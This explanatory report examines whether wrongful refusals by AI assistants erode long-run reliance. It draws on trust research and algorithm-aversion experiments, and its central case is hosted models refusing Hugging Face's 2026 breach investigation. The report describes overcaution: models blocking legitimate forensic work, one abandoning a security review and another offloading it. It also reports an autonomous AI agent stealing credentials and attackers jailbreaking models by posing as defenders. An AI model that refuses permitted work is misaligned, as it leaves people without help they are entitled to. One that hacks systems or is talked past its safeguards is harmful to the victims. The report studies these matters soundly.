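# How a single unhelpful refusal affects long-run reliance on AI assistants

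## Refusal, trust and reliance: the question and its terms

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Developers also train them to decline some requests, mostly to keep them from helping with crime, weapons or self-harm. A refusal is a response in which an assistant, or a filter around it, declines to do what the user asked. Some are wrongful refusals, in which the request was legitimate and the user should have been helped. Over-refusal is a system's tendency to produce wrongful refusals, which researchers usually report as the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

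A rate counts every wrongful refusal alike. Yet a declined joke costs the user very little, while a declined request in the middle of an emergency may cost a great deal and may also change what the person does next time. In July 2026, for instance, hosted models, which people reach over the internet on the provider's computers and under its rules, blocked requests from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during its investigation of a break-in. One might expect people in that position to drop the assistant and to stay away even after the provider corrects the fault. That claim has four links:

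1. One wrongful refusal lowers the person's trust in the assistant.
2. Lower trust leads the person to use it less.
3. The drop in use lasts for months.
4. The drop survives a fix, so that people stay away from an assistant that would now help them.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. If each link held for 70% of the people who had come through the earlier ones, only about 24% would stay away for good. People can also leave without losing any trust. Someone who needs an answer tonight and doesn't get one may find another tool that works and keep using it, without thinking less of the old one. No known study follows people from one high-stakes refusal through a later fix, so the evidence is piecemeal, and most of it bears on only one or two of the links.

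### Why assistants refuse, and what the user sees

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts some 8,600 refusals from public training datasets into categories by reason, under two headings. "Should not" refusals concern requests that the law, privacy or a content policy rules out. "Cannot" refusals occur when the model lacks a skill, a means of producing the output (a text-only model cannot draw), or information, such as news of events after its training data ends. Lack of ability and lack of knowledge should be treated separately because a user can often supply a missing fact but not a missing skill. The categories also overlap. A request to a text-only model for an obscene picture falls under both headings, and von Recum and colleagues gave up trying to make the categories mutually exclusive.

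Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety can look much the same to a user. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that they also look similar inside the model. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, another for that of a real private person, and the other two were harmless counterparts that the model should answer. In three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and a retrained version of each, they measured how internal activity shifted between answering and refusing. The shifts for knowledge and for safety pointed in largely the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. The signals that separated the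 two kinds emerged mainly in the last layers. On this account, the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it. It is unknown whether the same holds in the much larger commercial assistants.

The wording of a refusal does not always help either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and coded the reasons the models gave for declining. About 70% of the refusals appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. The older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Most of the refusals were presumably right because the prompts were harmful, but a person with a legitimate request learns just as little from a refusal that gives no reason.

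In another 2% of cases, a safety filter stopped the exchange and returned an error instead of a model's answer. These filters are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* describes a set that looks for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acknowledges that the filters sometimes catch legitimate queries. Because these programs are separate, a provider can fix the problem by loosening a filter in an afternoon without changing the model.

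A case from around the start of December 2024 shows how hard it can be to guess why an assistant refused. When users asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it stopped partway, erased its text and displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of failures and harms involving AI, OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A second report there traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter outside the model that cut off its output before it reached the user. Users could not have learned this from the message or from OpenAI's first explanation. OpenAI repaired the filter within days, though The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered the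 error, without explanation.

A user will probably try again later if they think a temporary glitch caused such a message, but they have less reason to if they think it reflects a rule or a limit of the technology.

Some restrictions produce no message. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Jonathon Ready (2026) quoted Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5, under which certain safeguards against building rival frontier models "will not be visible to the user" and make the model less effective. Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03%. Ready objected that customers who received a poor answer could not tell whether it reflected confusion, an unsolvable problem or a hidden restriction. Because the model does not openly decline, such a restriction falls outside the definition of a refusal, and its effect on users may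 be closer to that of a bad answer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what people believe or feel about a system's ability, honesty and goodwill, while reliance is consulting the system and acting on its output. The standard account comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. *Trust in automation* defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Experience and hearsay form beliefs, beliefs form this attitude, the attitude guides an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

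People also use assistants they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI tools but used them heavily. One called AI "terrible at math" and added that at two in the morning it was the only option. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the students were reporting their own habits. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that lower trust leads to lower use. Where the alternatives are worse or more embarrassing, a person may trust an assistant less after a refusal but keep using it as much as before.

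The effect of a refusal may also depend on which part of trust it damages. Lee and See drew on earlier work that bases trust on ability, integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and benevolence (meaning the trusting person well). A wrongful refusal could damage any of these, depending on whether the user sees a system too crude to understand the request, one that applies its rules arbitrarily, or one that assumes its users mean harm. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust alongside people's readiness to change a decision after talking to an AI. Of these dimensions, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, with a coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the view people had held beforehand. That result concerns advice within a single session, not whether people come back. If it carries over to repeated use, a refusal that merely offends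 will reduce use less than one that makes the assistant look incapable.

Two more terms from Lee and See help describe how long a loss of trust lasts and how it is repaired. Functional specificity is the degree to which people trust or distrust separate functions of a system instead of the whole. When it is high, a security analyst whose question is refused stops asking the assistant about security but keeps using it for everything else. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in the system over time. When it is low, trust reflects only the system's long-run record, so a recent fix barely changes it.

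### Use, misuse and disuse

Whether staying away is a mistake depends on what the system would have done for the person. Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for this in a 1997 article on human use of automation. "Use" is the voluntary act of switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, as when a crew stops monitoring an autopilot. (In AI safety the same word usually means employing a system to do harm.) "Disuse" is neglect or underuse of automation. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function with no regard for the people who must work with it.

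They considered false alarms a common cause of disuse, and put much of the blame on designers who ignore base rates when setting an alarm's sensitivity. Base rates matter for safety filters too. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If it catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops 990 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven blocks affect someone with a legitimate purpose. But while a pilot can ignore a false alarm and keep flying, a user whose request is blocked is left without an answer.

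For assistants, disuse is best defined narrowly, as not using a system when using it would leave the person better off. Many people who leave after a refusal don't fit this definition. Leaving is sensible if the assistant would refuse the same request again or a rival does the job equally well. It becomes disuse once the provider has fixed the fault and the person still uses something worse. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a fall in usage alone, and also need some measure of what the alternatives offered.

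### How a refusal differs from a wrong answer

Most experiments on lost trust in machines concern mistakes, including the research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err even though it outperforms the alternative. A refusal differs from a mistake in that the user sees it at once, whereas a wrong answer may go unnoticed for weeks or forever. A refusal also gives the user no false information to act on, but it leaves the task undone, which may be its worst effect when the task is urgent. It may also imply that the user has bad intentions.

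That last feature has no real counterpart in a wrong sales forecast. Linguists treat refusals between people as threats to "face", the self-image people try to maintain in front of others, and speakers usually soften refusals with apologies and explanations. Li and colleagues found little softening in the models they tested. Half of the models hardly ever apologized, and the refusals relied mainly on appeals to ethics, which present the request as the problem rather than a rule or a shortcoming of the system. Li and colleagues did not test how users reacted, so any effect on trust is conjecture.

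Research on alarms suggests that findings about one kind of failure may not apply to another. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how people stop reacting to an alarm when false alarms become frequent, but stop feeling safe while it is silent when it misses real events. This literature uses the word "reliance" only for feeling safe while the alarm is silent.

It is unclear whether a refusal by an assistant damages reliance more or less than an error does. A refusal could do less damage because it gives people no reason to doubt the answers the assistant does provide, or more because it leaves them without help when they need it and also insults them. Studies of errors can show that one bad experience is sometimes enough to change behaviour, but they can't establish the size of the effect for refusals.

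### An ideal study

Researchers could test the effect of a refusal directly by recruiting regular users of an assistant, each with a legitimate task and something real at stake, and randomly assigning them to receive either help or one refusal. Random assignment is essential because people whose requests trigger safety filters differ from other users. For example, they are more likely to work in security or medicine, and they might start and stop using the assistant at different rates even without a refusal. A third group could receive a wrong answer, to compare the effects of refusals and errors. Some weeks later, the provider would fix the fault and tell a randomly chosen subset of participants.

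Recording would then continue for at least six months and would have to cover rival assistants, since users who switch to a competitor look the same in one company's data as users who go back to working by hand. Trust would need a separate measure, because conversation logs leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust measures, describes a three-item scale whose scores changed when experimenters altered a system's trustworthiness. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

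A study needs roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share still using the assistant. By comparison, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 participants, who rated ready-made responses to scripted requests. Their ratings included willingness to use the system in future, scored on a seven-point scale immediately after reading each response. These scores record an intention, but don't show whether anyone acted on it.

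The full design would be unethical, since researchers could hardly justify withholding help from people in a real emergency. A provider could get fairly close without doing so. Many filters score each request and block those above a threshold. Legitimate requests just above the threshold should closely resemble those just below it, apart from being blocked, so comparing the two groups of users' later use would approximate a randomized experiment. Only the provider could make this comparison, because it requires both the filter scores and the usage logs.

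## Hosted models block Hugging Face's breach investigation, July 2026

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials. OpenAI later traced the agent to a test of its own models' hacking skills. Hugging Face published the main account of the response, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16.

Investigators had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They hoped to learn the order of events, which credentials the attacker had touched, and which traces would reveal the same intruder on other machines. They also had to separate real damage from decoys. They needed to work quickly because a stolen password works until someone changes it, so Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a long task step by step.

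The company first tried frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, for this analysis, using their providers' commercial interfaces. It sent them large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, along with traces of the channels the attacker used to control its programs. The providers' filters blocked these requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face said the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

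Hugging Face wrote that the switch had the "second benefit" of keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within its own systems. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own "vetted and ready before an incident". It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers.

Hugging Face's disclosure did not name the models. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, later told CNBC that it had tried several, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). In a longer technical report on July 27, Hugging Face named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Fortune reporter Emily Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us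 7 bullets* (2026). The wording implies the models did some of it. Neither article names an OpenAI model among those that refused.

Nearly everything known about the refusals comes from Hugging Face. Retellings such as the one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) rely on Hugging Face's disclosure and don't independently confirm it. OpenAI has confirmed only that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact. The disclosure doesn't include the text of the blocked requests or the replies, so readers can't tell whether the refusals came from a model or a separate filter.

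### Why the filters could not recognize a defender

Suppose a log contains a command that uses a stolen password to copy a database. An investigator who finds the command and an attacker who wants to improve it would paste in the same text. Both might ask what it does and why it failed, and the same answer would help both. A filter that reads only the text can't tell them apart, because it can't check who owns the database or whom the person asking works for.

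The person can explain that their work is defensive, but an attacker can say the same. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, describes recent breaches in which attackers tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. The breaches had made AI firms wary of easing their safeguards. At the time, Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block such work.

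The US government had also given providers a reason to be strict. In June the Trump administration used export controls to stop distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that affected cyber tasks. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). A month later, providers had more reason to fear letting an attacker through, which could get their product suspended for a while, than blocking a defender, which risked a complaint and perhaps the loss of a customer.

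The size of the job probably made the problem worse. If the agents split the 17,000 actions into 170 batches of 100, and a filter blocked each batch independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of the whole log getting through would be about 3%. The filter Hugging Face encountered evidently blocked far more than 2%, but even a low rate of over-refusal per request can spoil a long task. The batches with the most blatant attack code would also be the most likely to be blocked, and investigators need those most.

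### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and was helping the company's teams use its models to improve their defences. Under such a programme, a provider checks a customer's identity in advance, then permits security work that its filters would otherwise block. The check gives the provider some assurance about who is sending a request, which the text alone can't. OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply.

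This is the closest thing to a fix in the public accounts from that summer, but it is an odd case for studying whether people return after a fault is corrected, because the refusals that Hugging Face attributed to a named provider came from Anthropic's models, which OpenAI could not fix. Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' request for comment when the story ran on July 23. A security team in Hugging Face's position could sensibly start using OpenAI's models for forensic work and keep avoiding Anthropic's.

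OpenAI's step also exempted only one customer and did not make the filter better at recognizing defenders, so another company with a similar log could be blocked too unless it had applied beforehand. Few companies will think to apply before they need to, and an application in the middle of a break-in may come too late. Hugging Face's own acceptance became public eight days after the attack ended.

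Trusted access also carries a security risk, because an account with fewer restrictions is worth stealing, and the July attacker was collecting credentials. A provider can reduce that risk by monitoring how trusted customers use its models, but monitoring gives customers who worry about confidentiality another reason to keep such work on their own machines.

### Whether the switch was disuse

The incident is good evidence that refusals can immediately change what people use. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single refusal, because Hugging Face sent many requests to several models and was blocked repeatedly. A team blocked only once might have reworded the request and carried on.

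The episode also provides little evidence about trust, since Hugging Face needed to analyse a log and the hosted models would not analyse enough of it. *An AI security facepalm*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, attributes the choice to the responders' need for "a tool that worked". Jernite gave a similar explanation, saying that the safeguards couldn't tell whether the company was defending or attacking. That complaint concerns one function of the models and need not affect their use for anything else.

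GLM-5.2 did the job and kept stolen credentials away from an outside company, so the switch was not disuse in the sense of leaving people worse off. The confidentiality advantage would remain even if every provider opened its filters to defenders. A security team that discovered it by accident, because of a refusal, might well keep using its own model for forensic work, and would be right to if confidentiality mattered more to it than any gain in ability. Establishing disuse would require showing that a hosted model with trusted access would have served the team better overall.

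Hugging Face's account is also unusual because its business depends on open models and it was promoting GLM-5.2 before the attack. When the model was newly released, the company offered up to six hours of free computing for it, according to Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had earlier spoken out against restricting open models on safety grounds, and after the attack he told Forlini that such models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". On July 20, four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face's site carried Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a practical guide to running an open model for cyber defence.

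These interests are a reason for caution about the lesson Hugging Face drew, but they don't make its account of the refusals false. Despite its commitment to open models, the company tried hosted models first, even though GLM-5.2 was already available. It seems to have expected the hosted models to be better or more convenient for the job. A company with no stake in open models might have returned to hosted ones sooner, or might have had no alternative to switch to.

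A security team can follow the advice to keep a model ready by having an open model for emergencies while using a hosted one every day. This would reduce the harm from the next refusal with little effect on ordinary use. The backup could still gradually take over routine work if a team that had paid for the hardware and learned to run the model found it good enough.

Some signs suggest that Hugging Face did not cut ties with the providers. OpenAI's announcement included a statement from Delangue thanking the company for its collaboration, and OpenAI said Hugging Face's teams already had access to its models. However, admission to a programme does not show reliance on it, and a public statement written for a partner's announcement is poor evidence of private opinion. The accounts from July and August end too early to show which models Hugging Face used for security work after the emergency.

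Delangue also mentioned that a hosted service might flag a customer's account, in addition to refusing to examine malicious code. A team that fears this has a reason not to test whether a filter still blocks its work, so it may never notice if the filter improves.

### Other teams and other reasons to switch

At least one other team switched with much less at stake, since it was not under attack. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the team's attempt to review the security of its own open-source project with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using their makers' coding tools. One model stopped work early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model, so the team went elsewhere. If the two cases are typical, whether people switch may depend more on having a substitute available than on urgency.

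Hugging Face's experience may not be typical. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a developer's similar claim that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Stories like these spread because they support an argument about American and Chinese AI. A security analyst who got an answer after rephrasing a refused question would have little to write about. The published cases therefore can't show what share of blocked users switch or how many of them return.

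A rise in the use of open-weight models after July would not show that the refusals had a lasting effect either, since these models were gaining users for other reasons. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.2 cost less than the leading American models, came close to them in coding and agent tasks, and had climbed quickly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Developers and security teams also liked being able to run open-weight models on their own machines and adapt them to specialized tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.

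Before the refusals, the suspension of Fable 5 in June had already raised doubts about the reliability of US AI services. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the suspension as an opening for Chinese rivals. A company that moved to GLM-5.2 that summer may have been reacting to the suspension, the price, Hugging Face's story or a refusal of its own. Usage charts can't distinguish between these reasons, and a customer who left because of the suspension may not return just because a filter has improved.

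### The argument over the filters

Many commentators took the incident as proof that the filters hurt the wrong people. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that the filters had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Olejnik expected the gap to widen as open models improve.

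*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, made the fullest version of this case. The safety penalty is the friction that safeguards meant for the general public create for legitimate security work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco argued that hosted models used to make up for this friction because they reasoned and wrote code much better than open ones. By August 2026, open models had closed most of that gap, and the newest hosted models had tighter filters.

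Bianco's remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organization has the final say over what its AI may do. To achieve this, a security team can keep its hosted model for everyday use and add a fallback for tasks that the model refuses, or it can replace the hosted model with one that will not refuse them.

Bianco wrote that the move to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. That is plausible, because setting up a new model takes time, but Hugging Face did not report a delay in its disclosure. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business includes hosting open models, whereas most security teams lack the hardware and experience. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without expensive servers. If a hosted model refuses to help such a company, the company may have to work without AI assistance, and it may return to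 the same model the next day because it has no alternative.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the filters were creating an opening for competitors but said the answer "is not simply to remove them". Kothari wanted providers to replace a uniform refusal policy with "controlled capability allocation", which gives different customers access to different capabilities. Trusted access is a version of this. Delangue objected on X to helping "just a few selected" defenders and wanted all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, which no vetting scheme can offer.

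Much of the disagreement is about what attackers can get elsewhere. If open models are nearly as good at hacking as hosted ones, the filters slow defenders down and deny attackers little, but if hosted models are well ahead, removing the filters would give attackers new capabilities. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, which the company was testing with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses in its public products. The incident shows how dangerous such models can be without those safeguards, which supports keeping some of them, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would have held against a determined criminal.

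Bianco also advised organizations to track how often their models refuse. A team could then tell whether a provider's filters were improving for its work, if it kept sending some of that work to the hosted model after finding another model.

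## Experiments in which people see an algorithm make a mistake

Hugging Face's switch to another model is weak evidence about trust, but experiments can provide better evidence by giving people a free choice. In the best-known experiments, people see a statistical model make some mistakes and then choose whether to rely on it or on a less accurate human forecaster.

### Betting on a forecast

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies with almost 2,400 people in total. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants, which included details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted as a percentile how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

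The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, each followed by the true result. Another made its own 15 predictions and saw how they turned out. A third group saw both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then predicted results for ten more applicants. Before starting, they had to choose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for all ten, and they earned $1 for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

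In a later study with a different task, 1,036 people recruited online predicted where US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. They made ten practice forecasts and then a single paid one. Dietvorst and colleagues published the choices as a chart, but two reanalyses of their data give the counts. Collins's *An example data analysis* gives them for the business school task, and *Reproducing the original findings* gives them for the airline task.

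| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model, business school task | Chose the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own predictions | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's predictions | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model make predictions reduced the share of people who bet on it by about 40 percentage points in the first task and 14 in the second. People's own mistakes were larger on average than the model's, but seeing them did not make people less willing to rely on their own predictions.

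Avoiding the model cost participants money. In the business school task, its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, the averages were 49 cents for the model and 30 cents for people. These sums are small, but an organization that rejected a more accurate model for admissions or medical diagnoses would make worse decisions for as long as it did so.

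Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one smaller study this difference could have been due to chance. Not knowing that the model was better therefore doesn't explain the result. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement isn't the whole explanation either.

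The studies also measured trust separately from choice. In the business school task, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. This loss of confidence accounted for only part of the drop in use. People who had seen both sets of predictions estimated afterwards that the model's would come within five percentiles 37% of the time and their own 32% of the time. Yet fewer than a quarter of them had bet on the model, so a survey of their beliefs alone would have missed much of the change in their behaviour.

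Participants saw the model make many mistakes, so these results don't show the effect of a single one. An average bonus of $1.78 over ten predictions means that the model came close enough to earn the dollar only about 18% of the time. At that rate, participants watched it miss about 12 times out of 15. No group saw a model that was always right, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the first miss from the effect of later misses, or from the effect of learning that the task is very hard.

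Unrealistic expectations probably made the disappointment worse. In the airline task, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it would actually get six.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarizes later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that suggests another explanation. People may accept more very bad forecasts from humans in exchange for a better chance of a very good one. The 2015 data fit this poorly, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. Still, the two explanations could apply to different people or tasks.

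### Bad advice after good advice

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) describes the closest experiment to a wrongful refusal, because the failure followed a good record. Participants received advice from either a computer or a human expert. According to SiliconANGLE, the advice was correct several times and then deliberately bad. People advised by the computer quickly began to ignore much of its advice, while many of those advised by the human kept following the advice. Prahl and Van Swol found no general preference for human advice, so the difference depended on the bad advice.

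*Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that combines this experiment with two others, also found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice. The effect was stronger when the automated adviser had replaced a human. A company that replaces its helpline staff with a chatbot might therefore lose more goodwill after a failure than one whose customers have only dealt with software.

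At least one later forecasting experiment, however, found no aversion to the algorithm immediately after it gave bad advice, and its results suggested that people favoured the algorithm more as the tasks went on.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite of aversion. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did so when estimating quantities from a picture and when predicting the popularity of songs or whether people would be attracted to each other. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected the reverse.

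The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose control groups also preferred the model. The most likely explanation for both the initial preference and the later avoidance is that people expect a lot from an algorithm they haven't seen at work, then rate it lower once they see how often it errs. Both sets of studies also suggest that people are less willing to give up their own judgement than someone else's. Participants in the 2015 studies bet on the model more often against another person than against themselves.

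### Letting people adjust the result

In three further studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the result with adjustments of only a few percent. Giving people a say in what went into the algorithm helped less.

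*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) is a newer replication. The experimenters asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. They told participants that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average, a large error given average demand of 190, but didn't show them its mistakes. Among participants who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged or do without them. The group that could adjust the predictions was also more accurate, with an average error of 110 bicycles compared with 128.

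Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants charts of how the model reached its predictions. The charts made little difference, with 64% of those who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60% of the others. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts, but letting participants correct the output clearly had a larger effect than explaining it.

### Whether visible improvement restores reliance

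When participants in the 2015 studies compared people with models, they thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that belief causes aversion to algorithms, people should be more forgiving of an algorithm that visibly improves. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction.

The researchers recruited 452 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants imagined managing a call centre and predicted the number of calls on a given day from six facts, such as the day of the week, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. After eight practice rounds, they completed a ninth in which an accurate answer earned a bonus. In that round, they made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own.

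The experimenters described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software, but its estimates were the same either way. Some participants first saw these estimates in the ninth round. Others also saw them during practice, next to the true number of calls. For some of this second group, the adviser's error stayed at around 5% or 6% for most of the practice and ended at 4.5%. For the rest, it fell from 12% to 4.5%. The improving adviser had the higher average error, 6.3% compared with 5.5%, so better average performance could not explain a preference for it.

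Berger and colleagues measured reliance as the weight people gave to the advice:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 5,000 calls, sees advice of 6,000 and settles on 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%. The scale runs from 0% (ignoring the advice) to 100% (adopting it completely). The averages for the six groups were as follows.

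| Experience with the adviser | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| None before the paid round | 58% | 75% |
| Eight rounds without clear improvement | 64% | 40% |
| Eight rounds with clear improvement | 55% | 64% |

People who had watched the software make steady errors gave its advice far less weight than people who had never seen it work. The same errors did not reduce reliance on the human expert. People gave much more weight to software that improved than to software that didn't, and the gap between software and expert disappeared. Both differences between the software groups were statistically significant, but the gap between the expert (64%) and the software (40%) after steady errors was only marginally significant. People new to the adviser gave the software more weight than the expert, but that difference could have been due to chance.

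"Restores" overstates this result. Each group consisted of different people, so nobody in the experiment lost trust in the software and then regained it. Those with the improving version saw its worst error in the first round and progress after that. They also couldn't opt out of seeing its estimates.

It is also unclear whether the low weight of 40% was a mistake. Berger and colleagues designed the adviser to be about as accurate as people working alone, who had an average error of 5.5% in a pilot test. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is best to give each a weight of 50%. The people who had seen steady errors were closer to this than those who had seen nothing and gave the software 75%. Their lower reliance may have been a sensible correction of excessive faith rather than disuse.

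In experiments with 905 people, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from improvement, reported in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*. Participants' preference for humans over AI shrank considerably when both got better over time, in tattoo design, law, logistics and sales. The experiments tested how people evaluated AI and human performance, not whether they would go back to a system that had failed them.

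### Errors by generative AI

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, which makes it closer to today's assistants than the forecasting tools above, which all return a number. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to follow another person's instructions. They randomly assigned participants to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. To keep participants' attention, they paid them 10 cents for each correct guess about whether the tool would succeed.

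Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would pay 50 cents. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants bought access at that price if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, a participant's best strategy was to bid exactly what access was worth to them, because they might overpay if they bid more and might miss a price they would have accepted if they bid less.

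More failures reduced reliance slightly. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool's success rate had carried over to the new diagrams, access would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Its value therefore fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only six. People seem to have undervalued the tool after one failure and judged it about right after five. They may also have doubted their own ability to write good instructions, which would lower bids in every group.

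Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' general expectations of AI's performance did fall more after easy failures, so here too a difference in beliefs came without a clear difference in behaviour.

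People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may be an exception. Those in this group who saw five failures bid significantly less when the failures were on easy diagrams. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. An assistant that declines an obviously harmless request also fails at something that looks easy, and newcomers might hold that against it more than experienced users do.

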